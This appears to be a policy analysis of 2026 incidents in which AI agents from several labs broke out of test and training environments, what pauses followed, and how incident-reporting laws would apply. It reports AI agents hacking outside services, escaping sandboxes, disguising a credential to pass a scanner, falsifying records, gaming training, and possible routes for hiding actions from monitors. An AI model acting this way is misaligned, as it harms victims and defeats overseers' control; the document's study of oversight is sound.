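Meta said in August that one of its models had exploited a weakness in another company's service after Irregular accidentally gave the model internet access. According to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had altered the victim's internal environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had also exploited a real website in Irregular's tests.

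Before the Medicare breach, OpenAI's agent had been asked only to find out how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, read some of the internal program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

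The damage was slight, but the case weakens Anthropic's view that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack. OpenAI's agent did something similar while looking up health statistics. The case doesn't show that Claude would do the same, because OpenAI's model is different and lacked the usual public safeguards.

### How one disclosure led to others

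Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and had identified three breaches by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations, except for one organisation it had not yet managed to reach. Irregular told OpenAI about the breached website on 29 July and told Google about the Gemini breaches around the same time.

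OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its training after the Hugging Face breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The review covered billions of test and training runs.

The first two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the breaches, and the Australian government's systems did not detect the intrusion either. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package, but Anthropic learned of the attack only from its own search. If Hugging Face had not noticed hundreds of agents in its systems, the earlier breaches would probably have stayed undiscovered for longer.

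The shared contractor spread the problem to several companies but also made it easier to warn them. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the common fault to a single scenario, whose fictional company name matched a real domain. Irregular argues that the later disclosures are "not materially separate incidents". This explanation fits only one of Anthropic's first three breaches, since each used a different scenario. A trigger that required several incidents might not be met if an official counted one faulty test as one incident, but it could be met if the official counted every attacked organisation.

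By the end of July, Irregular knew that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been involved. The public learned about them one company at a time over the next seven weeks. Irregular says it timed its report to follow its customers' public comments.

### The breach that the first search missed

In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set that its July search had missed, which contained the January breach by the early version of Opus 4.6. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the much larger search that followed. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. Anthropic reports that this search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

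That is reassuring about the number of serious breaches, but it depends on Claude judging Claude's behaviour. METR can provide a better check. Its agreement runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. OpenAI had given METR much narrower access after the Hugging Face breach.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the breaches. On 30 July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. By 31 August it was also blaming the models' recklessness, and in September it withdrew its claim about what they had believed. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking unless the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may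 have stopped by chance, since it continued in most reruns.

The detection lag ends only when someone recognises both the harm and its cause. For the July disclosures, it ended in late July if the cause was a misconfigured test, but possibly not until the end of August if the models' recklessness was also a cause. A regulator acting on Anthropic's first account could have accepted a repair to the tests as sufficient.

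### What the companies released in the meantime

A range below means that the company gave only the month of the breach. The releases include only those with known dates or an established order, so there may have been others.

| Breach | Breach to discovery | Discovery to telling the victim | Breach to publication | Releases before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 | 6–8 months | up to 39 days | 221–251 days | Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Mythos Preview (selected partners), Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 5 |
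| Anthropic's earliest in April | 85–114 days | 3 days | 91–120 days | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Gemini | 2–3 months | no date given | 110–140 days | unclear, as Google withheld the version |
| Medicare portal | up to 55 days | at least 29 days | 97 days | GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach by 12 August, while its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, a week before it told the Australian government about the breach. The government therefore had no chance to cite the breach in objecting to either decision. OpenAI later drew criticism for not mentioning the breach when Sam Altman met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, according to HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*.

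The breach also came 23 days before the one at Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed it at once, it would have had another reason to stop the tests before its agents attacked Hugging Face.

OpenAI emailed an inbox that the agency responsible for Medicare uses for security tips from the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, puts the email at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. That was 84 days after the breach by its American date, or 83 by its Australian date. Staff found the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office and the main cybersecurity officials heard of it after nine days. The government was slow too, but OpenAI had already kept the information to itself for at least four weeks.

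Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York on 23 September that he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Anthropic's July disclosure supports his point. It was partly wrong about the cause, but Anthropic made it within a week of discovery and could correct it later.

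Google informed the three companies and federal authorities but chose not to publish the breaches, and it confirmed them publicly only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google did so on a Friday, which was 18 September. Google reasoned that there had been no damage and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to find its security weaknesses. The comparison is weak, because a company that runs a bug bounty has invited the attempts.

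After a Reuters story led OpenAI to discuss another incident, the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment found during training or evaluation, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

### Why nobody noticed during the tests

The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in July, but live monitoring reduced the time to detection from months to three days. On 25 July, the institute began a test in which it deliberately gave models internet access. Its monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving models from another laboratory. It told OpenAI on 3 August.

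Anthropic had monitored some high-risk tests live, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling was unlikely to catch such a rare fault. Its first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A random 1 per cent sample of those runs would have had about a 6 per cent chance of including at least one of the six.

Irregular says monitoring is also harder in these tests than in most settings because the models are supposed to attack, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything they do. The breaches usually came hundreds of steps into a simulation, and customers typically wanted results within 48 to 72 hours.

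Anthropic has since tested its new monitors on the behaviour in the first three incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen detected it reliably. Another kind, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led it to treat the situation as not real.

### What Anthropic halted

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), tests inside the company resumed after a brief pause, and outside testers had resumed by 31 August. The pause in outside testing of unreleased models therefore lasted at most 39 days. Before restarting, Anthropic introduced software that blocks a model when it tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. It also asked outside testers to check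 that their systems were sealed.

A separate halt covered training. Reinforcement learning takes place in environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts tasks and earns rewards. Anthropic paused the higher-risk environments for its unreleased models for "several weeks" but did not give exact dates. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some environments were still waiting for human review or better monitoring software.

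In Fortune, Nolan (2026) described the halt as a pause in training unreleased models, which makes it sound broader than it was. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes it more narrowly. According to Anthropic, the halt did not cover pretraining or the lower-risk environments, although the company separately delayed one model's pretraining by about a month.

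The halt on training did apply to unfinished models, including possible successors to Mythos 5. Halting outside tests prevents another breach during testing, but it is harder to justify for long because it also cuts off one of the few sources of independent evidence about a new model. If testing paused for a long time, releases would need to pause for as long, or customers could receive models that outsiders had barely examined.

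In February, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to fool its training process, for example by writing notes to a "reviewer" nobody had mentioned. Without waiting for harm to outsiders, it interrupted training, discarded three days of progress, changed the environments and resumed from an earlier version. Going back also removed what the model had learned in those days, which a pause like OpenAI's does not do. This worked because Anthropic noticed quickly. After three months, it would have had to discard much more training.

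In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. But in its security work that spring, the company overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, and the breaches happened during evaluations. Some reviewers had also dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, much as OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test continue in June.

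Newer models behaved better when Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that the setting was simulated, so they may behave differently on the real internet. Even so, a halt that froze new releases and left Mythos 5 available would have kept the worse-behaved model in use. Anthropic's own halts left Mythos 5 available, and some partners still had access to it at the end of August. It runs without the cybersecurity safeguards that the company puts on its general products.

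## OpenAI's September 2026 pause after a warning during training

Like Anthropic, which had interrupted Mythos Preview's training in February, OpenAI stopped models in 2026 because of what it saw during training and internal use. These cases test whether a halt can reach a company's newest model if it doesn't require serious harm to outsiders first.

### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited number of staff used it under monitoring, and it misbehaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed.

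In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's internal messaging system, but the contest's instructions called for a public submission. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one followed the contest's instructions and submitted its results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but several contestants had already seen it and used the method in record-setting entries. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and disguised a login credential to get it past a security scanner.

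OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions and built a monitor that follows a whole session rather than single actions. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company rated everything they missed as low severity. One of the misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to stop, but it timed out. OpenAI seems to have based the rating more on what happened than on what the model attempted.

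OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It gives no dates for the pause, so the pause's length is unknown. The halt reached a very new model before release, but it covered only that model's internal use. On the day OpenAI published this account, it also linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach and shut down the service that ran its training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Better monitoring of one internal model had not stopped those agents.

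### From the alert to the pause

On Sunday 20 September 2026, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The agent's task was to find information about the author of a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. Once it had a working connection, it sent 18 more questions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, which quotes OpenAI's incident report. Fourteen contained clues from the task, and four asked for further ways to reach the web.

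An alert went to a human reviewer, but the run did not stop automatically as it should have. This caused confusion about whether it was supposed to stop at all, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. That was about two hours later than allowed under the 30-minute rule OpenAI had adopted after the July breach.

OpenAI decided not to resume training that model. The training rewards had already penalised this behaviour, but the penalty had not been enough to prevent it. Unlike Anthropic in February, OpenAI had no obvious training error to correct.

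The company also paused work on its other top models, but the start date of that pause is less certain. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as restarting on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September, and unwire.hk, a Hong Kong technology site, gives the same dates. But OpenAI wrote in its incident report that it had stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause the rest. The Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), placed that decision hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. The 11 days may therefore count from when OpenAI stopped the affected run, in which case the wider pause lasted only about six days.

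### Two explanations for the pause

Friday's disclosure concerned events from the summer, when OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions while gathering information from US government websites. Some found developer keys at the Department of Education, and others took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. OpenAI warned the agencies, and none of the incidents appeared to expose non-public information. Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently belonging to OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

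The Associated Press tied the pause to this probing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's report instead linked the pause to the event of 20 September. OpenAI's explanation is more convincing because it identifies the assumption that failed. The company had approved the training on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. Other runs relied on the same assumption, which is a reason to stop them too. Bad publicity about the government sites may still have influenced the timing.

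The lag depends heavily on which explanation is right. OpenAI halted weeks or months after the first events if the probing was the reason, but took at most about five days if the reason was the September escape, much less than in July. The table measures the July response from the 27 June alert, which was not the first warning.

| Interval | July breach, from the alert of 27 June | Event of 20 September |
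|---|---|---|
| To stopping the runs concerned | 22 days | about 2½ hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert |
| To a wider halt | 23 days | at most about 5 days |
| To telling the public | 24 days | about 5 days |

Some of the improvement came from circumstances. The September report concerned one agent in one run, whereas the July breach had involved hundreds. OpenAI was also reviewing its models' past activity, and by late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Staff who had spent two months on this review were unlikely to dismiss an alert about internet access. A company that had gone a year without an incident might react more slowly under the same rules.

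By the definitions used here, the September event was at most a near miss. Rediff's *OpenAI Halts AI Model Training Over Internet Access Breach* (2026) describes it as less severe than earlier incidents, and Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach was still the worst OpenAI had seen. A harm-based trigger would not have caused this halt. The halt came while the model was still in training because OpenAI acted when a safety assumption failed, before knowing whether anyone had been harmed.

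### What stopped and what continued

The pause covered "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for OpenAI's most capable models. Inference means running a trained model. The pause was broader than the first halt in July, which had covered only some uses in research clusters.

The pause covered only OpenAI's most capable models, and OpenAI decided which models those were. It is not entirely clear from the company's wording whether the pause included training without tools. When OpenAI restarted on 1 October, it reported resuming reinforcement learning and internal inference, so pretraining may have continued throughout. Customers probably kept their access too, since the only use OpenAI reported resuming was internal.

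OpenAI used the pause to look for other weaknesses by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to Asianet Newsable, the agents used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services to reach the live internet and communicate across barriers meant to separate them. If OpenAI had repaired only the gap from 20 September and then resumed, those other routes would have remained open. This testing itself used models with tools, so OpenAI must have either exempted it from the pause or run it with less capable models.

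The company also reported finding no route that agents could easily use without its monitors detecting them. This assurance is limited, because a capable model might manage a difficult route. The finding supports restarting with close monitoring, provided that the monitors work and somebody responds to their alerts.

### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

At about the same time, on 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI later described the decision as a delay to allow more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

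OpenAI paused training after a single event in one run, but withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's results in pre-release tests. In both cases it acted before the public could use the model, which is earlier than a halt triggered by harm to customers could have happened.

On 17 November, 50 days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use and for building into other products. Six days later it began offering a version of GPT-6.2 Sol in ChatGPT for everyday conversation. OpenAI had shelved one version but kept developing the next, which is reasonable if it used the extra time to correct the fault. However, a regulator who had banned GPT-6.1 Astra in September would have needed a new or broader order to cover GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

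### What now triggers a stop

On 18 November OpenAI set out its new practices for research, internal deployment and release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, the company trains frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation. In October it had attributed this change to the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. The models practise on stored web pages instead of the live internet. OpenAI also wants a safety case to support training as it proceeds.

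OpenAI's training runs now stop automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. This is probably the most important of the changes. The agent in September was already supposed to have no live internet access, so a ban alone would not have helped. Staff lost time because an automatic stop failed and they were unsure what to do next.

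OpenAI also introduced a system called Control Room on 9 November, which can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order. It works from the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own off switch. However, it shortens only the time between the order and the stop. If staff spend two hours deciding whether to give the order, stopping the model in 35 seconds rather than five minutes will make little difference.

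The trigger for training cannot simply carry over to internal deployment. Employees may then give a model access to the wider internet and to the company's messages, code and infrastructure, so reaching the internet is no longer a sign that something has gone wrong. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring for attempts to get around restrictions or send data out. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the monitoring covers every internal use that involves tools. Someone still has to judge whether a model is exceeding its task, which can be hard when each action looks acceptable on its own, as happened with the long-running model.

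The automatic stop ends only the run in which a model reached the internet. OpenAI ended such a run by hand on 20 September. The company's leaders decided separately to pause everything else, and pausing other models would presumably take a separate decision again.

### Who could check OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI judged how serious the warning was, chose the scope of the pause and decided when to end it. The company had said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", a test that depended on its own confidence. It published its detailed account of the restart on 23 October, 22 days after training had resumed. By then, outside objections could no longer have kept the models idle while someone checked the repairs.

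There was some reason to object, because on 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, found in a pilot review earlier in the year. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI's case for the September run had rested partly on its monitors detecting any escape. They detected the one that occurred, but the review suggests that a different agent might have avoided them.

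A pause also costs the developer money and delays its work. OpenAI later said that stopping had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. OpenAI deserves credit for pausing anyway, but these pressures are also a reason not to let OpenAI alone decide how long the next pause lasts.

In November, California sued OpenAI, and Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. Staff from all four will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. Apollo's team of six will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would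 detect this.

Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the terms fall short of the promise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

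Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In a case like September's, internal messages could show whether staff thought a run should have stopped and who decided otherwise.

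METR's part of the agreement comes closest to checking a decision to resume training. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI signed the agreement 46 days after it restarted training.

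## What incident-reporting laws would have changed

In September 2026 OpenAI decided for itself when to tell the public about the agent that had reached the internet. Incident-reporting laws limit that freedom by setting deadlines. Three laws apply to the largest developers or soon will: California's SB 53, in force since January 2026; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027; and the EU's AI Act. Developers can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act.

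### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The following events qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that leads to death or bodily injury
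- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (tests designed to provoke such deception don't count)

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amendment that settled the RAISE Act's final wording, uses the same definitions.

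These thresholds exclude most of the known harm from 2025 and 2026. A chatbot that encourages a suicide has not clearly escaped human control, and an intrusion that costs its victim a few million dollars falls far below the monetary threshold.

The EU's definition is broader. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists deaths, serious damage to physical or mental health, permanent disruption of critical infrastructure, and major security breaches, including the theft of model weights. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from the Dutch AI policy organisation ALLAI, adds violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to property or the environment. Because serious harm to one person's health is enough, the EU rules could cover a death like those in the lawsuits over GPT-4o, if the model contributed to it. California's rules almost certainly do not.

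### Deadlines, recipients and powers

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| Deadline if death or serious physical injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | Within the range above |
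| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission and national authorities |
| Are internal models covered? | Yes | Yes, if developed or operating in New York | Disputed |
| Can the authority order a stop? | No | No | The Commission can recall models |

The 24-hour report goes to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police. In New York the developer must still report to the new office within 72 hours, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

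In the EU, developers have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. They must then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) says that resolving an incident includes assessing and reducing the systemic risks connected with the model, as well as repairing the harm where possible. OpenAI's repair of its package server in early July would probably not have resolved the incident, because it left the agents' behaviour unchanged.

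New York's wording matters as much as its shorter deadline. In California, a developer might argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until someone senior recognised it as one. In New York, the reporting period also starts when the developer learns facts that would justify a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, even if nobody at the company draws that conclusion.

The two state laws punish a failure to report but don't let anyone halt a model. Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's fines, which go up to $1 million per violation. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so even the smallest of these would lose less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue to one fine. Fines under New York's RAISE Act reach $3 million for repeat violations. The act also forbids large developers to develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing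 a disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, and the penalty for not filing it is $1,000 a day.

California's Office of Emergency Services can pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies. One of them would then need separate legal authority to order a halt, and time to decide.

The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, these include the power to demand information, access models and recall them. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A recall takes a model away from customers, so it would not by itself stop a developer from training a successor or using one internally.

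### The Hugging Face breach under these laws

It is unclear whether California law required OpenAI to report the breach. The breach killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the law's clause on deception could apply.

The agents got around OpenAI's controls. METR found that they had falsified some records, though they rarely appeared to be trying to fool people. The agents also evaded automated security checks at both companies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking rather than deception, so the exception for tests probably doesn't apply.

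It is harder to say whether the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had ordered, and the law names that kind of conduct. But OpenAI could argue that nothing in the breach pointed to damage on the scale the law requires. A cautious developer would have reported the breach, but a reluctant one would have had a reasonable argument for not doing so.

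In the EU, whether OpenAI had to report the attack depends on which model a regulator looks at. The Next Web points out that the duty to report serious incidents applies once a developer places a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that led the attack.

Kwon and Casper read the rules more broadly. They rely on Recital 97 in the AI Act's preamble, under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. The Act defines putting a system into service to include supplying it for the developer's own use. On this reading, the rules would usually cover an internal model that works as an agent with tools and network access.

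OpenAI could reply that it was only testing the research model, since the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that these boundaries are untested. However, GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale and accounted for about 5 per cent of the activity. If a released model's involvement is enough, OpenAI had an incident to report even if the research model was exempt.

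Even if all three laws had applied, they would have changed little after OpenAI recognised the breach on 20 July. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public the next day, well within every deadline.

The laws could have mattered more if the reporting period had started with an earlier warning. The table shows the reporting deadline for each possible starting point, assuming that the event qualified for reporting and that New York's law was already in force.

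| Event that starts the clock | Date in 2026 | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team notices agents on the internet | about 26 May | 10 June | 29 May | 28 May–10 June |
| Staff confirm use of the message board and let the test continue | 27 June | 12 July | 30 June | 29 June–12 July |
| OpenAI connects its agents to Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July | 22 July–4 August |
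| OpenAI knows of the Medicare breach | by 12 August | 27 August | 15 August | 14–27 August |

Counting from 27 June, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on the second day of the breach, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen 11 days before the breach began. The difference could therefore have decided whether a regulator heard in time to ask OpenAI to stop its tests.

That would have required OpenAI to regard the event of 27 June as reportable, which is doubtful. The agents had moved through its network but had not yet harmed anyone outside the company, and the on-call staff did not think it serious enough to interrupt the run. New York's "reasonable belief" rule would not solve this, because the facts must still meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

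### The Medicare portal

The Medicare breach was even further from meeting the American definitions. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had reached patients' records, nobody was hurt, and the known facts don't suggest that the agent was deceiving OpenAI. In the EU, the breach would probably have been too minor to count as a serious incident. It is also unclear whether rules about the European market cover an unreleased model's attack in Australia.

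A reporting deadline would have made a difference if the definitions had been broader. OpenAI knew of the breach by 12 August and wrote to the Australian government on 10 September. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 27 August, 14 days before that letter and one day before OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run. New York's deadline would have expired 13 days before the restart and 19 days before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

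But the report would have gone to an American state office. Neither state law requires a developer to tell the victim. New York's office may, but need not, pass reports to "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign government.

### Why a deadline leaves detection untouched

The time from the harm to the report is the detection lag plus the time the developer then takes to report:

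time from harm to report = detection lag + reporting time

A deadline that runs from discovery limits only the reporting time. In the Medicare case, the detection lag was up to 55 days and the reporting time at least 29, for a total of 84. A 15-day deadline would have cut the total to 70 days, and a 72-hour deadline to 58. Even a duty to report immediately would have left a delay of up to 55 days. If OpenAI discovered the breach before 12 August, more of the delay was avoidable.

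A reporting deadline that starts on discovery also gives a developer no reason to search for incidents. Anthropic did not discover the January breach by an early version of Opus 4.6 until August. Before then it had nothing to report under SB 53, however the law defined an incident, and a less careful company might never have looked.

The EU code partly addresses this by requiring developers to watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of serious incidents, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report them. These measures would have done little in Australia, where the government's own systems had not detected the intrusion.

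According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission also wants developers to document relevant information continuously, because it believes evidence is often scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a developer learns of an incident. OpenAI's repair in early July caused this problem by wiping the agents' first message board. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and make companies publish the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did.

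California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents. Hugging Face could have done so on 16 July, four days before OpenAI recognised its own part in the breach, but it could not have named the developer. The state may review reports from the public, but it has to review only those from developers.

### What summaries of internal use could reveal before harm

Both state laws also require large developers to send regulators, usually every three months, a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, a developer can set a different schedule if it is reasonable and the developer tells the state in writing. In New York, the office has to agree to the different schedule.

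California could in principle have learned about the research model from these summaries before the breach. OpenAI reportedly began training it on 11 June, 30 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A report due every three months has about a one-in-three chance of falling within any given 30-day period. If OpenAI reported at the end of each calendar quarter, a summary would have been due on 30 June, three days after staff confirmed what the agents were doing.

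Such a summary could have mentioned the unauthorised internet access in May and the message board. But OpenAI's leaders had missed the message board's significance, so whoever wrote the summary might have left it out. The summaries are confidential, so outsiders can't check what OpenAI reported.

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the laws on internal models: unclear scope, assessments tied to fixed dates, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them.

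They note that both state laws require developers to review risks and safeguards before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but don't define the word. A developer could call months of daily use a continuing experiment. This weakens those reviews but matters less for incident reporting, because the duty to report covers any frontier model, and California asks whether an incident involved internal use. The rule on summaries doesn't use the word "extensively" either. The scope problem is larger in the EU, where the rules may not apply to an internal model at all.

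Fixed reassessment dates work poorly for models that developers change constantly. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that is assessed in January, then retrained daily and connected to new tools in February. By March it may have very different abilities, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. The EU code instead ties reassessment to events such as an increase in computing power or access to more tools. This suits internal models better, but the developer still decides whether a change is material.

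The most serious of these problems for a halt is that regulators depend on companies for information. California and New York receive summaries rather than the test results, and neither law provides for an independent check. In the EU, developers file detailed reports when they place a model on the market, but for a purely internal model the Commission mainly sees a general description of the company's safety procedures.

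The power to demand more information helps a regulator only if it knows what to ask for and whom to ask. New York's registration rule identifies the companies but not their internal models. Kwon and Casper find the same difficulty in a bill introduced in the US Senate in September 2025. The bill would let federal officials obtain code, training data and model weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant models applies only when a developer releases them outside the company.

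Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives. An inspector at OpenAI in June might have seen the same alert as the on-call staff and would have had less reason to let the run continue. But the inspector would have needed considerable expertise to recognise the danger, since the staff who built and ran these systems had missed it.

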